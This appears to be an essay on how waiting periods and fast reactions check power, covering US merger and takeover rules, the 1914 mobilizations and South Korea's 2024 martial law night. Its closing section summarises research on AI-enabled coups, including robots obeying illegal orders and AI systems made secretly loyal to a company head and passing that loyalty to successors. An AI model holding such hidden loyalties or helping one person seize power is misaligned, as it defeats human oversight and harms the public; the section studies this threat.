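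Stapp, writing on a competition-law blog, accepts the method but doubts that it shows harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if official statistics put them in the same industry, but those categories are much broader than real markets. For example, a funeral home in Ohio does not compete with one in Oregon. Some of the additional mergers may also have been useful deals that were not previously worth the paperwork. Wollmann acknowledges that the results do not establish whether the higher threshold was good policy.

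His research on dialysis clinics answers part of this criticism. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to clinics near home, so it is much clearer which clinics compete. About 4,000 clinics changed owner between 1996 and 2017, and buyers had to report only around half of these purchases. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90 per cent of cases. It almost never did so for unreported purchases, even when they created a local monopoly. After unreported purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent, and the share of patients admitted to hospital rose by 4 points from 64 per cent.

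### Takeover bids and the Williams Act

A merger normally needs the consent of both companies' boards. A bidder can bypass the target's board by making a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders. In the 1960s, a bidder who paid in cash had to disclose very little and could set almost any deadline. Some bidders gave shareholders about a week and bought shares in the order they received them.

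Suppose a share trades at $50 and its owner thinks it is worth $70. A bidder offers $60 a share for just over half the company's shares, first come, first served, until Friday. The owner would like everyone to refuse. But if enough others sell, the bidder will control the company and may run it in its own interest rather than the other shareholders', and the remaining shares could end up worth less than $60, so the safest course is to sell at once. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder can win at a price most of them consider too low.

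The Williams Act of 1968 made bidders say who they were, where their money came from and what they planned to do with the company. It let shareholders take their shares back during the first seven days. If shareholders offered more shares in the first ten days than the bidder wanted, the bidder had to buy the same proportion from each of them. A bidder who raised the price had to pay the higher price to everyone. The Act set no minimum period for offers, but in 1979 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule that required them to stay open for at least twenty business days.

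The rules on equal treatment matter as much as the extra time. Warren Hastings broke up the coalition of 1780 by offering each ruler a separate settlement, and his opponents would probably have fared no better with another month to think. A bidder who must offer all shareholders the same terms can't divide them this way, so no shareholder gains by selling first.

Shareholders use the time to judge the offer. The target's board has ten business days to tell them whether it recommends acceptance, and it can look for a better offer in the meantime. A rival bidder needs the time most, because it has to study the company and raise the money. In 1980 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Michael Bradley found that the average premium, the amount by which a cash offer exceeded the market price, rose from about 32 per cent before the Williams Act to about 53 per cent after it. The increase is roughly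 what one would expect if rival bidders had been arriving too late before the Act, although other things changed in the same years, including state takeover laws.

A bidder may also buy a large stake quietly before making an offer. The Williams Act therefore requires anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent (originally 10 per cent) of a public company, and may want to influence how it is run, to disclose the stake. The deadline used to be ten days, during which the buyer could keep buying from people who did not know that a bid might follow. In October 2023 the SEC shortened it to five business days, effective February 2024.

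### Who has to wait

Most American mergers are not subject to the waiting rules. Reportable deals make up only about 15 to 20 per cent of merger activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Yet they accounted for 16 of the 18 mergers that the agencies acted against in the year to September 2025. Part of this gap exists because large deals are more likely to do serious harm, but the dialysis study suggests that size is far from the whole explanation.

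A company can also take over a market through acquisitions too small to report, much as a state can seize territory a little at a time. For most of the period Wollmann studied, a dialysis company could buy a rival chain of a dozen clinics without notifying the FTC. PYMNTS's *The Hart‑Scott‑Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) finds that after the reporting threshold rose in 2001, companies relied more on series of acquisitions and on acquisitions within their own industry.

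Other deals avoid the wait because they are not formally acquisitions. In a "reverse acquihire", one company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology but leaves the other company in existence. Microsoft did this in 2024 with Inflection, an AI start-up. In March 2026, the agencies asked the public whether the filing rules should cover such arrangements.

The agencies also depend on companies to file honestly. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it had altered or withheld documents in some filings and had failed to make others. The rules on disclosing large shareholdings similarly depend on investors to comply. Elon Musk reported his stake in Twitter eleven days after the deadline in 2022, and the SEC later alleged that he had saved at least $150 million by buying more shares in the meantime. His lawyer rejected the accusation.

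A waiting period is a preventive check, but companies obey it largely because of a retaliatory check, the threat of punishment afterwards. The threat is credible because a merged company still has offices, bank accounts and customers within reach of American courts, and will probably want the agencies' approval for another deal. An actor that expected its gains to put it beyond the reach of any court would have little reason to wait 30 days.

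### The costs of making companies wait

Every company that files has to wait, although 92 per cent of filings lead to no investigation. While they wait, financing can become more expensive and employees may leave. *MA Review in the AI Era* (2026), from the App Association, a technology industry group, calls the burden of filing a "merger tax". It objects especially to a longer form that the FTC introduced in February 2025. The FTC estimated that this form took an average of 105 hours to complete, compared with 37 for the old one. A federal court struck down the new form a year later, finding that the FTC had not identified any illegal merger in 46 years that it would have stopped. The FTC appealed, and the old form came back into use. The ruling is a good argument against asking companies for more information, but it doesn't remove the requirement to give notice and wait.

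Wollmann estimates that reporting every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, and cost the government $10 million. He leaves out the cost to companies. Even if each of the roughly 2,000 unreported changes of ownership had cost $100,000 to report, the total would have been $200 million, less than a tenth of the benefit. However, the benefit is estimated from a model, and few industries have such small local markets or put lives at stake so directly, so the results for most software mergers, for example, would be very different.

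The objection to delaying takeover bids is that delay protects incumbent managers. Managers of badly run companies are the most likely to lose their jobs in a takeover, and a slow process gives them time to prevent it. Higher premiums help shareholders who receive an offer, but they also make bids more expensive, so some are never made. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1981 that shareholders in general lose when there are fewer bids, because the threat of a takeover keeps managers working hard even at companies that nobody bids for.

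Congress took this danger seriously enough to reject an early proposal that bidders give notice before starting an offer. In 1982 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required 20 days of such notice. As a similar precaution, the merger rules make the second wait for a cash bid depend only on the buyer's answers, so a target that opposes the bid can't prolong the wait by withholding its own documents.

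Lucian Bebchuk, another legal scholar, replied in 1982 that delay can make takeovers work better by allowing an auction, which makes the company more likely to go to whoever can make the best use of it. This argument supports a fixed waiting period after which the shareholders decide. It gives much weaker support to the "poison pills" that boards adopted later in the 1980s. These make a takeover ruinously expensive by letting every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a steep discount. A board with a poison pill can hold off a bidder for far longer than twenty business days.

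Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, resisted a bid from Air Products in this way for a year, until a Delaware court upheld its poison pill in February 2011 and Air Products gave up. Air Products' last offer was $70 a share. In 2015 Airgas agreed to sell itself to Air Liquide for $143 a share. The board's defenders see the higher price as vindication, but share prices in general had risen by about half in between, and the shareholders of 2011 never got to decide whether to accept the $70 offer.

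## July 1914: armies that mobilized by railway timetable

The armies of 1914 had to wait before a major attack because most of their soldiers were at home. Continental states trained young men for two or three years, then sent them back to civilian life but could recall them. To mobilize, a government called these reservists back to their units and sent the units to the frontier by train, along with their guns, horses, fodder and field kitchens. This multiplied the size of an army in about two weeks.

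Staff officers spent years preparing the railway timetables, according to The National Archives in London. Every unit had to be ready to board a particular train at a set hour. The French plan moved nearly three million men in 4,278 trains. One late train could delay many others, so the planners ruled out improvisation. Apart from Russia, no great power had tried its plan in practice.

No government could call up millions of men without its neighbours noticing, so each could expect several days' warning of a major attack. Five great powers were nevertheless at war within twelve days of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, which counts against the idea that slowness keeps the powerful in check. Some historians have blamed the railway timetables.

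### Germany's race against Russia

According to Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*, the Russian General Staff estimated in 1913 that Germany would be ready in 12 days, Austria-Hungary in 16 and Russia in 13 to 15, although Russian troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia would take 40. France, which had short distances and good railways, expected to be ready at about the same time as Germany.

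Germany lay between two allies, France and Russia. In 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the German General Staff, proposed to fight them one at a time. As 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* explains, most of the army would march through Belgium and the Netherlands, go around the French border fortresses and destroy the French army about forty days after mobilization, then turn east. The plan relied on Russia reacting too late to prevent France's defeat, which could not then be reversed.

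Schlieffen wrote when defeat by Japan and a revolution had badly weakened Russia. In 1906 German intelligence thought the Russian army needed 30 days to mobilize, and it would then have had to advance into Germany. By 1913 Russia expected to be ready in about two weeks, when most of the German army would be in France for nearly four more weeks. Yuri Danilov, a senior Russian staff officer, counted on 60 days to attack East Prussia while the Germans were busy in the west. The plan Russia adopted in 1912 called for an invasion before mobilization was complete.

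Germany's plan therefore left no time to spare, and a change to the route made this worse. Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, decided not to invade the neutral Netherlands, so that Germany could trade through Dutch ports if Britain blockaded it. His armies then had to pass through a narrower corridor past Liège, a Belgian fortress city with a vital railway junction. They needed its bridges and tunnels intact, so they had to take the city before the Belgians could prepare to defend it.

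Other countries could mobilize and then keep their armies behind the frontier while diplomats talked. The German plan had no such pause, because units of the standing army were to attack Belgium and Luxembourg as soon as mobilization began. According to the political scientist Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, the planners kept the attack on Liège so secret that even the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it. The Kaiser may not have known either.

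### From 25 July to 4 August

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria blamed Serbia, and Germany promised Austria its support. The two governments hoped Austria would crush Serbia before the Entente of Russia, France and Britain could intervene. But Austria did not send its ultimatum until 23 July, and its army could not invade Serbia until the middle of August. Austria declared war on 28 July anyway, partly to prevent mediation.

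| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Austria mobilizes against Serbia. Russia and France secretly begin preliminary measures |
| 26 July | The first reports of the Russian measures reach Berlin |
| 27 July | German intelligence concludes that Russia is preparing to mobilize |
| 28 July | Austria declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilization, against Austria only. Britain warns Germany that it would probably join a wider war |
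| 30 July | At 3 a.m. Bethmann urges Austria to negotiate. At 6 p.m. Russia orders general mobilization |
| 31 July | Berlin has reliable confirmation by 11.45 a.m. and orders preliminary measures at 1 p.m. Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop, and France 18 hours to promise neutrality |
| 1 August | France and Germany order mobilization. Germany declares war on Russia and sends troops into Luxembourg |
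| 2 August | Germany demands free passage through Belgium |
| 3 August | Belgium refuses. Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

The Russian measures of 25 July followed a regulation that the tsar had approved the year before. It created a "period preparatory to war", during which the army could take steps to make a later mobilization faster. Partial mobilization was meant as a warning to Austria that would not threaten Germany. But after Russia's ministers had announced it, the generals told them that no plan for it existed, and that improvising one would throw the railways into confusion if Russia later had to mobilize against Germany as well. The tsar approved general mobilization on 29 July, withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day.

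### A lead of one to three days

Van Evera collected leaders' statements about time during the crisis and found that they thought a lead of roughly one to three days would matter. General Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, warned the cabinet that once Germany began to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up its reservists. Moltke told the Austrians that every hour of delay made things worse. A Russian minister foresaw "certain catastrophe" if Russia waited. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seemed to think that Germany could start two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

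A head start in mobilizing is worth trying for only if the other side will not notice and respond at once. French and Russian leaders feared that Germany could hide its first steps. Russia also had reason to worry about Austria, because in 1912 its intelligence service had missed an Austrian mobilization just across the border. On 28 July Joffre received a week-old telegram from the French ambassador in Berlin and concluded that Germany had been preparing in secret for at least seven days.

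Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, apparently thought Russia could keep even a general mobilization secret for a while. But on the morning it began, the German ambassador arrived at his ministry with one of the red posters calling up reservists.

Secrecy gained very little time. Van Evera estimates that governments usually picked up signs of a rival's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within one or two days. Moving first rather than second gained a government two to four days at most. When Russia ordered general mobilization, Germany took only 19 hours to confirm the news and order its own first measures. Getting its army ready would take about twelve more days. Governments could do little to speed up the trains once a crisis had begun, so they could be ready sooner mainly by mobilizing earlier.

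Russia, France and Germany tried to conceal four of the five steps that Van Evera considers most important: the Russian preliminary measures, the Russian general mobilization, the French preliminary measures and the attack on Liège. Russia announced the other step, its partial mobilization. Van Evera has little direct evidence of why leaders acted, and he relies partly on the memoirs of men such as Joffre and Sazonov, who had good reason to say afterwards that waiting would have been dangerous. He concludes only that the war was pre-emptive "in some modest measure", meaning that governments acted partly to stop their rivals from moving first.

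### Why the warning did not keep the peace

States mobilized whether they meant to defend themselves or to attack, so their neighbours could not be sure which they intended. Early Russian mobilization endangered Germany because it left the German army less time to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight. Germany therefore had to mobilize early too, which alarmed France and Russia in turn.

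Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, later explained why he had not asked Russia to hold back. He knew Sazonov would say that Germany was much readier for war and that Russia would run a tremendous risk by delaying. Grey did not think this unreasonable. Russia's war plans were also entirely offensive, so it had no purely defensive preparation that he could have asked for instead.

The reaction-time condition leaves this out, because it treats the check as harmless to everyone except an actor bidding for power. When states check each other by arming, one state's reaction is the first visible sign of danger to another. Faster reactions can then make everyone less safe. (Nuclear forces create the same incentive when warning times shrink to minutes, and a government might feel it towards a rival's AI project.)

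Diplomacy suffered first. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) is a forum whose contributors disagree about who was responsible for the war, but its main essay, by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, shows how late serious diplomacy began. Until 29 July Germany assumed that Russia was bluffing. At 3 a.m. on the 30th, fifteen hours before Russia ordered general mobilization, Bethmann told Austria to accept a negotiated settlement. On the 31st Grey was ready to promise that Britain would not intervene on the side of France and Russia if they refused a reasonable German proposal, but by then Germany was responding to the Russian mobilization. Luigi Albertini, author of a major history of the crisis, thought Grey should have acted six or seven days earlier.

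Because a few days mattered so much, it was also hard to trust anyone who wanted to talk. In 1912 a Russian military document had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while the army prepared. On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day, the French advised Russia to say that it was slowing its preparations but to continue them. German leaders would have had trouble telling an honest offer to negotiate from an attempt to gain three days.

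The allies' commitments to each other left even less time. Germany tried to split its opponents by asking France to stay neutral, much as Warren Hastings had split his in India, but France refused. Under a military convention of 1892, France and Russia had each promised to mobilize if Germany or its allies did, and had agreed roughly how many men each would provide. These commitments made the coalition much more reliable than the one Hastings faced, but they also helped turn a quarrel over Serbia into a war in western Europe.

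Van Evera puts most of the blame on European generals' mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage, when machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger. If a slightly larger army could win a quick and decisive victory, a few days' lead might decide the war. But if defenders could usually hold, a government could wait, because it would lose some ground by starting late and still be able to recover. On this account, the danger came from leaders believing they had much less time to react than they really did.

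### Did the timetables cause the war?

This idea is best known by the title of the historian A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969), which argued that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. The failure of Russia's partial mobilization supports his argument. So does an exchange on 1 August, when the Kaiser briefly hoped to keep France and Britain out of the war and asked Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised".

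But until 1913 the German General Staff had prepared a plan to deploy mainly against Russia. If Moltke had not cancelled it, the army would not have needed to improvise one. Van Evera notes that officers in both Germany and Russia seem to have exaggerated how hard the plans were to change. They thought partial mobilizations were dangerous, so they had little reason to prepare for them. The timetables were rigid largely because soldiers had already decided which wars they were willing to fight, and German political leaders had approved their plans. The tsar's change of mind on 29 July also shows that a ruler could still stop a mobilization at the last moment.

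In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg argues that governments knew what they were risking. Russia's leaders hid their preliminary measures because they knew Germany might respond, and everyone understood how quickly the crisis could then escalate. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, also did not act as though events had dragged him into war. On 6 August he wrote that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation, because France would then face the same threat again later.

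Trachtenberg also doubts that there was a promising negotiation for the military to interrupt. Bethmann began to press Austria only when he learned that Russia had ordered partial mobilization, so the military measures that cut diplomacy short had also helped to start it. Trachtenberg still thinks it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilization prevented a process that would normally have led to an agreement. In his view, Russia mobilized too quickly, Britain was too slow to act diplomatically, and Germany showed no real interest in a settlement until the very end.

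Trachtenberg's account is better than Taylor's, although some of the decision-makers understood less than he suggests. Sazonov may have thought he could mobilize without Germany finding out at once. Bethmann knew that mobilization was dangerous, but he didn't know that the German army's plan required an attack on Liège almost immediately.

Two of Trachtenberg's critics in the forum think that Germany wanted war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because this might be its last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. France and Russia would have preferred peace, and mobilized only because they correctly believed that war was days away. If so, the exact order of the mobilizations hardly matters. The historian Stephen Schuker reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that some French and Russian generals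 also favoured an early war, but says they had little power, whereas Germany's leaders were looking for an excuse to strike first.

There is strong evidence that German leaders favored war in 1914 partly because they expected their position to worsen. In May 1914 Moltke urged the German foreign secretary to provoke a war soon, because Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Bethmann admitted in 1918 that the war had been "in a certain sense" preventive, and that the army had told him Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

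Bethmann's message to Austria in the early hours of 30 July is harder to explain if Germany simply wanted war. Copeland and Schuker see Germany's delays largely as an effort to make Russia take the blame. Van Evera suggests that German leaders preferred a war against France and Russia to peace, but preferred peace to a war that also included Britain. If so, they had good reason to retreat after Grey's warning on 29 July. Trachtenberg instead thinks Russia's partial mobilization changed Bethmann's mind. Bethmann learned of the warning and the mobilization on the same day, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

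If Copeland and Schuker are right, another week of diplomacy would probably not have prevented the war, and the incentive to move first explains little about why it broke out. The timetables would still explain why a war over Serbia began in Belgium. The warning from slow mobilization would also look more useful, since it helped France and Russia prepare against a state that meant to attack them.

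Time may also have mattered on a scale of years, not just days. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years, and the German General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest it would have almost no chance of winning. Schuker calls the danger hypothetical, since Germany had no intelligence that a stronger Russia would be hostile. Robert Jervis, who introduces the forum, thinks German fears were not unreasonable. Russia's growth was slow and visible, so Germany had several years to respond. If Germany chose war because of that growth, having years to react gave it time to start the war and did not keep the peace.

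### The Marne

The Germans took longer to capture Liège than they had hoped, but they did so in time for their main advance. Their armies then marched through Belgium and about a hundred miles into France. By Joffre's reckoning, that is as much ground as France would have lost by mobilizing eight to ten days late, but losing it did not decide the war. While the Germans advanced on foot, Joffre moved troops by rail from the eastern frontier to the area around Paris. In early September he and the British counter-attacked near the river Marne, and on the 9th the Germans began to retreat. This was almost exactly forty days after mobilization, and Schlieffen had expected the French army to be destroyed by then. 1914-1918-Online attributes the German failure to poor communications, too few divisions and exhausted troops.

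Russia invaded East Prussia in mid-August, long before Germany could have defeated France. Sergeev counts 26 Russian divisions against 16 German ones, but the smaller force won. On both fronts, an army that seemed to have fallen too far behind still had time to recover.

As early as 1905, Moltke predicted that a war with France alone would be a long and tedious struggle that would exhaust both peoples. The fighting lasted until November 1918. By then Britain had raised an army of millions, Italy and the United States had joined the coalition, and Germany had defeated Russia but could not hold out in the west. The coalition had enough time to stop Germany from dominating Europe, but about nine million soldiers died in the war.

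## South Korea, December 2024: a martial law decree undone in six hours

In July 1914 a few ministers and generals committed their countries to war within days. Most democracies take much longer to pass an ordinary law, because their constitutions require legislators to consider the same proposal several times. A British bill normally goes through three readings in each house of Parliament. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between.

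James Madison defended this kind of delay in the *Federalist*, essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay in 1787 and 1788 to support the proposed American constitution. In number 62 he argued that a senate would protect the public because anyone plotting to seize power would need the agreement of two separate bodies, and because a second chamber would be less likely to give way to the sudden passions of a large assembly. In number 63 he added that voters sometimes demand measures they will soon regret, and that a senate could hold these back "until reason, justice, and truth can regain their authority".

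Only part of this argument is about time. Tempers need time to cool, but a senate that refused its consent would stop a plot however quickly it voted.

In Federalist No. 70, Hamilton argued for a single chief executive because one person can act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group, and he recalled that Rome had appointed dictators in times of danger. Emergency powers take this reasoning furthest by letting a president do immediately and alone what would normally require a law, or what no ordinary law could allow. The public loses the delay and second opinion that lawmaking provides, so anyone who is to check the president must also act quickly.

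### The 151 votes

South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law. Under Article 77, the president may declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency that calls for troops. The government can then suspend warrant requirements, restrict the press and public meetings, and take special measures over the courts and the executive, but the article gives it no such power over the Assembly. If a majority of all the Assembly's members ask the president to lift martial law, the president must do so.

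Lifting martial law takes 151 votes in the 300-seat Assembly, and an absent member has the same effect as one who votes no. A president who wants to keep martial law in force only has to keep 150 members out of the room. But the Assembly has a single chamber, which makes it faster. A senate of the kind Madison wanted would also have had to meet and vote that night.

The president must also hold a cabinet meeting before declaring martial law. Yoon Suk Yeol, the conservative president who declared it on 3 December 2024, held only a cursory one. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, he called in six ministers to tell them his plan, sent for six more to make up a quorum, and began once four of those had arrived. He did not notify the other seven. Several people at the meeting have testified that Yoon told them of his decision and did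 not ask for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The cabinet could only have advised him, so only the Assembly could make him stop.

### The night by the clock

Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that Yoon wanted to stop the opposition, which had a majority in the Assembly, from blocking his policies. He announced martial law in a televised address that began at 10.23 p.m., according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*.

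| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10.23 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10.59 p.m. | Air controllers tell the special forces' helicopters to wait outside Seoul |
| 11.00 p.m. | A proclamation by the martial law command bans political activity. Police are already blocking the Assembly's main gate |
| 11.11 p.m. | The helicopters get clearance to enter Seoul |
| About 11.48 p.m. | Airborne troops reach the Assembly |
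| 12.54 a.m. | Helicopters leave their base with a second load of soldiers |
| 1.02 a.m. | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to lift martial law |
| 1.14 a.m. | The second load lands. The helicopter leaves about three minutes later |
| 4.30 a.m. | Yoon's government lifts martial law |

Members of the Assembly learned of the decree immediately because Yoon announced it on live television. They also decided quickly what to do. Rumours of a martial law plot had circulated in Seoul for months, as the historian John Delury notes, and members knew which vote they needed.

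Asia Business Daily's *Chief Park Taejin Stands Against Martial Law Troops at the National Assembly* describes a party aide who found police at the Assembly's main gate by 11 p.m. and got inside only just before midnight, after a struggle. According to Choi (2026), in the Korean report *Martial-Law Army Leaders All Sent to Prison*, the police shut out everyone, including members, once they had checked the proclamation. Some members climbed over the walls. By 1 a.m., 190 members were in the chamber, 39 more than they needed, and they passed the resolution about two minutes after introducing it.

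The vote obliged Yoon to lift martial law, but the constitution sets no deadline, and he took almost three and a half hours. According to The Korea Times (2024), he visited the martial law command's control centre soon after the vote, reportedly to encourage the officers there. Investigators suspect some senior officers of preparing a second declaration of martial law after the vote, but this is still an allegation (SBS Star, *Court Denies Arrest Warrant for Former JCS Chairman Kim Myung-soo*). Yoon complied with the vote at 4.30 a.m. (CSIS, *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*).

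### The helicopters that had to wait

Some accounts give much of the credit to a colonel who controlled flights over Seoul. *The professional duty to resist unlawful orders*, an article on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, says Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused the helicopters permission to enter the city's airspace three times, starting at 10.46 p.m., because no one would clearly state the purpose of the flights. The article says the refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes and gave enough members time to reach the Assembly.

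*On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reconstructs the flights from a full transcript of the helicopters' radio traffic, which confirms a shorter delay. At about 10.59 the Capital Defense Command, which guards Seoul, told the pilots to hold, and they circled for about 12 minutes, until about 11.11. The higher figure may include time before take-off, since the helicopters were still preparing to leave at 10.55. But even the full period from the first refusal at 10.46 to the clearance at 11.11 was only 25 minutes.

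Airspace control therefore did hold up the troops, but probably for less than 40 minutes. The delay was partly routine and partly Kim's decision. The procedure entitled him to ask what the flight was for, and he kept refusing to approve it when he got no clear answer.

The lost minutes also delayed the second trip. Helicopters that had dropped off their first soldiers went back for more, and one landed with them 12 minutes after the vote. The hold at the start of the night may not have decided the outcome, however. The pilots also lost time at their base, where they complained by radio that the soldiers had not even approached the aircraft. A few dozen more soldiers might not have stopped the vote either, given how the ones already at the Assembly were behaving.

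### Where the 159 minutes came from

The Assembly voted to lift martial law 159 minutes after Yoon went on air to declare it. His commanders had planned to give it much less time. According to an account in Asia Business Daily, two airborne brigades had orders to reach the Assembly by 11 p.m. but arrived 48 minutes late.

| Stretch | Minutes | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| From the broadcast until the troops were due | 37 | Yoon announced martial law before his troops were in place |
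| From then until they arrived | 48 | Unprepared units and the wait for airspace clearance |
| From their arrival until the vote | 74 | Crowds and Assembly staff in the way, and soldiers who held back |

Without the last two stretches, the members would have had 37 minutes on a winter night to find out what was happening, cross Seoul and get past the police, and many would have failed. The soldiers would also have had an easier task, because they could have locked an almost empty building with little violence. When the soldiers did arrive, they could stop the vote only by dragging elected politicians out in front of cameras.

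Yoon seems to have understood that the troops had to act before the members could vote. CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law* reports that, according to the indictment, he told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, to "quickly get inside" because the members did not yet have enough votes.

Poor planning explains part of the delay. The airborne units were unprepared because they expected their commanders to cancel the operation. Army chief Park An-su, whom Yoon's defence minister named martial law commander, said he first learned of martial law from the broadcast, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Commands Martial Law*. The Korea Times (2024) cites reports that the defence minister thought the plan had leaked that afternoon and hurried to carry it out. Secrecy gave the Assembly less warning but also left the army less time to prepare.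 A better organized president could avoid most of these mistakes, for example by sending troops before going on television.

There is also good evidence that many soldiers did not want to succeed. The Capital Defense Command sent about 200 troops to the Assembly. About 40 entered the grounds, but none got into the main building, according to The Korea Times (2024). Their commander, Lee Jin-woo, said that Yoon repeatedly told him to bring the members out. When Lee passed this order on to his subordinates, they told him it could not be done, and he did not repeat it.

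Yoon had also sent soldiers to the National Election Commission to look for evidence of voter fraud. The Korea Times (2024) reports that some of them stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store until the Assembly had voted. They removed no servers. The legal director of the military counterintelligence command and all six of her colleagues had objected to the search.

Some of these accounts come from officers who had a strong motive to say they had stalled. A lawyer for the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, claimed that Cho had defied Yoon three times, but a court later sentenced Cho to 12 years in prison. Others did not hesitate, including troops of the 707th Special Missions Group, who broke the Assembly's windows and cut off its power. The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports that a court sentenced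 their commander to 12 years in prison.

The judges who convicted five senior commanders in September 2026 took into account that Lee had told his men to go unarmed and that Park had forbidden the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. But Choi reports that they attributed the lack of direct force largely to citizens who resisted and to field commanders and soldiers who carried out their mission passively.

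The crowds and cameras helped by giving soldiers more reasons to hold back. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) reports that people went out to protest as soon as they heard the broadcast. At 1.14 a.m. a helicopter crew worried over the radio about reporters taking pictures.

Live coverage may also have affected what soldiers expected of one another. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (*46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), the AI risk researcher Tom Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so people who stage coups try to convince every unit that the others have already gone along. This is why they often capture radio stations. In Seoul, the television channels stayed on the air, and soldiers could learn that the Assembly had voted against martial law. Lee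 withdrew his troops after the vote without waiting for Yoon to end martial law.

Members of the National Assembly had to act quickly, but they were in time partly because other people slowed the army down. In the reaction-time condition, the members controlled how long their response took, and reluctant soldiers lengthened the time available for it.

Yoon maintains that he meant martial law only as a warning to the opposition, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). If so, there was no race, the Assembly was never in much danger, and we can learn little about checks from that night. But a warning did not require sending a second load of special forces, or urging commanders to get inside before enough members had gathered.

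### What the courts have decided

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Judge Jee Kui-youn found that Yoon had sent soldiers and police to seize the Assembly, arrest politicians and establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time, as OPB's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports. The court considered it a mitigating factor that the plan was imprecise and mostly failed, according to Financial News (2026).

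Yoon has appealed. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the court will rule on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, *Two years after martial law*, 2026). He is already serving a final sentence of seven years for offences that include resisting arrest and violating the rights of cabinet members. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut another of his sentences from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). That case concerns drones he sent over North Korea in October 2024, allegedly to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law. If the charge is true, Yoon was preparing his bid for power at least two months before he announced it.

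The five senior commanders received between 9 and 18 years. In all, prosecutors have indicted 75 people, 56 of them on insurrection charges, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. Courts have acquitted 15 of the 56 at their first trials. In November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that martial law had been unconstitutional, but that a defendant is guilty of insurrection only if he at least accepted that the constitutional order would be undermined. The second finding may help some of those who are appealing.

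These punishments could make soldiers more willing to refuse next time. In April 2026 the Seoul High Court also held that officials do not have to follow unlawful instructions, according to the Korea Herald. But the message to officers is not entirely clear, because those now on trial include Cho Sung-hyun, a former commander in the Capital Defense Command who had testified that he stopped reinforcements from reaching the Assembly.

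### If the soldiers had been machines

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, which spreads power through society. A leader would need almost no one's cooperation if AI systems did all that work.

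Such systems might be openly loyal to one person. In one hypothetical case, an army buys combat robots in a hurry because a rival country is arming. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

Loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could replace its engineers with obedient AI systems, leaving no human engineer to notice or object, and order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until some of them controlled military equipment.

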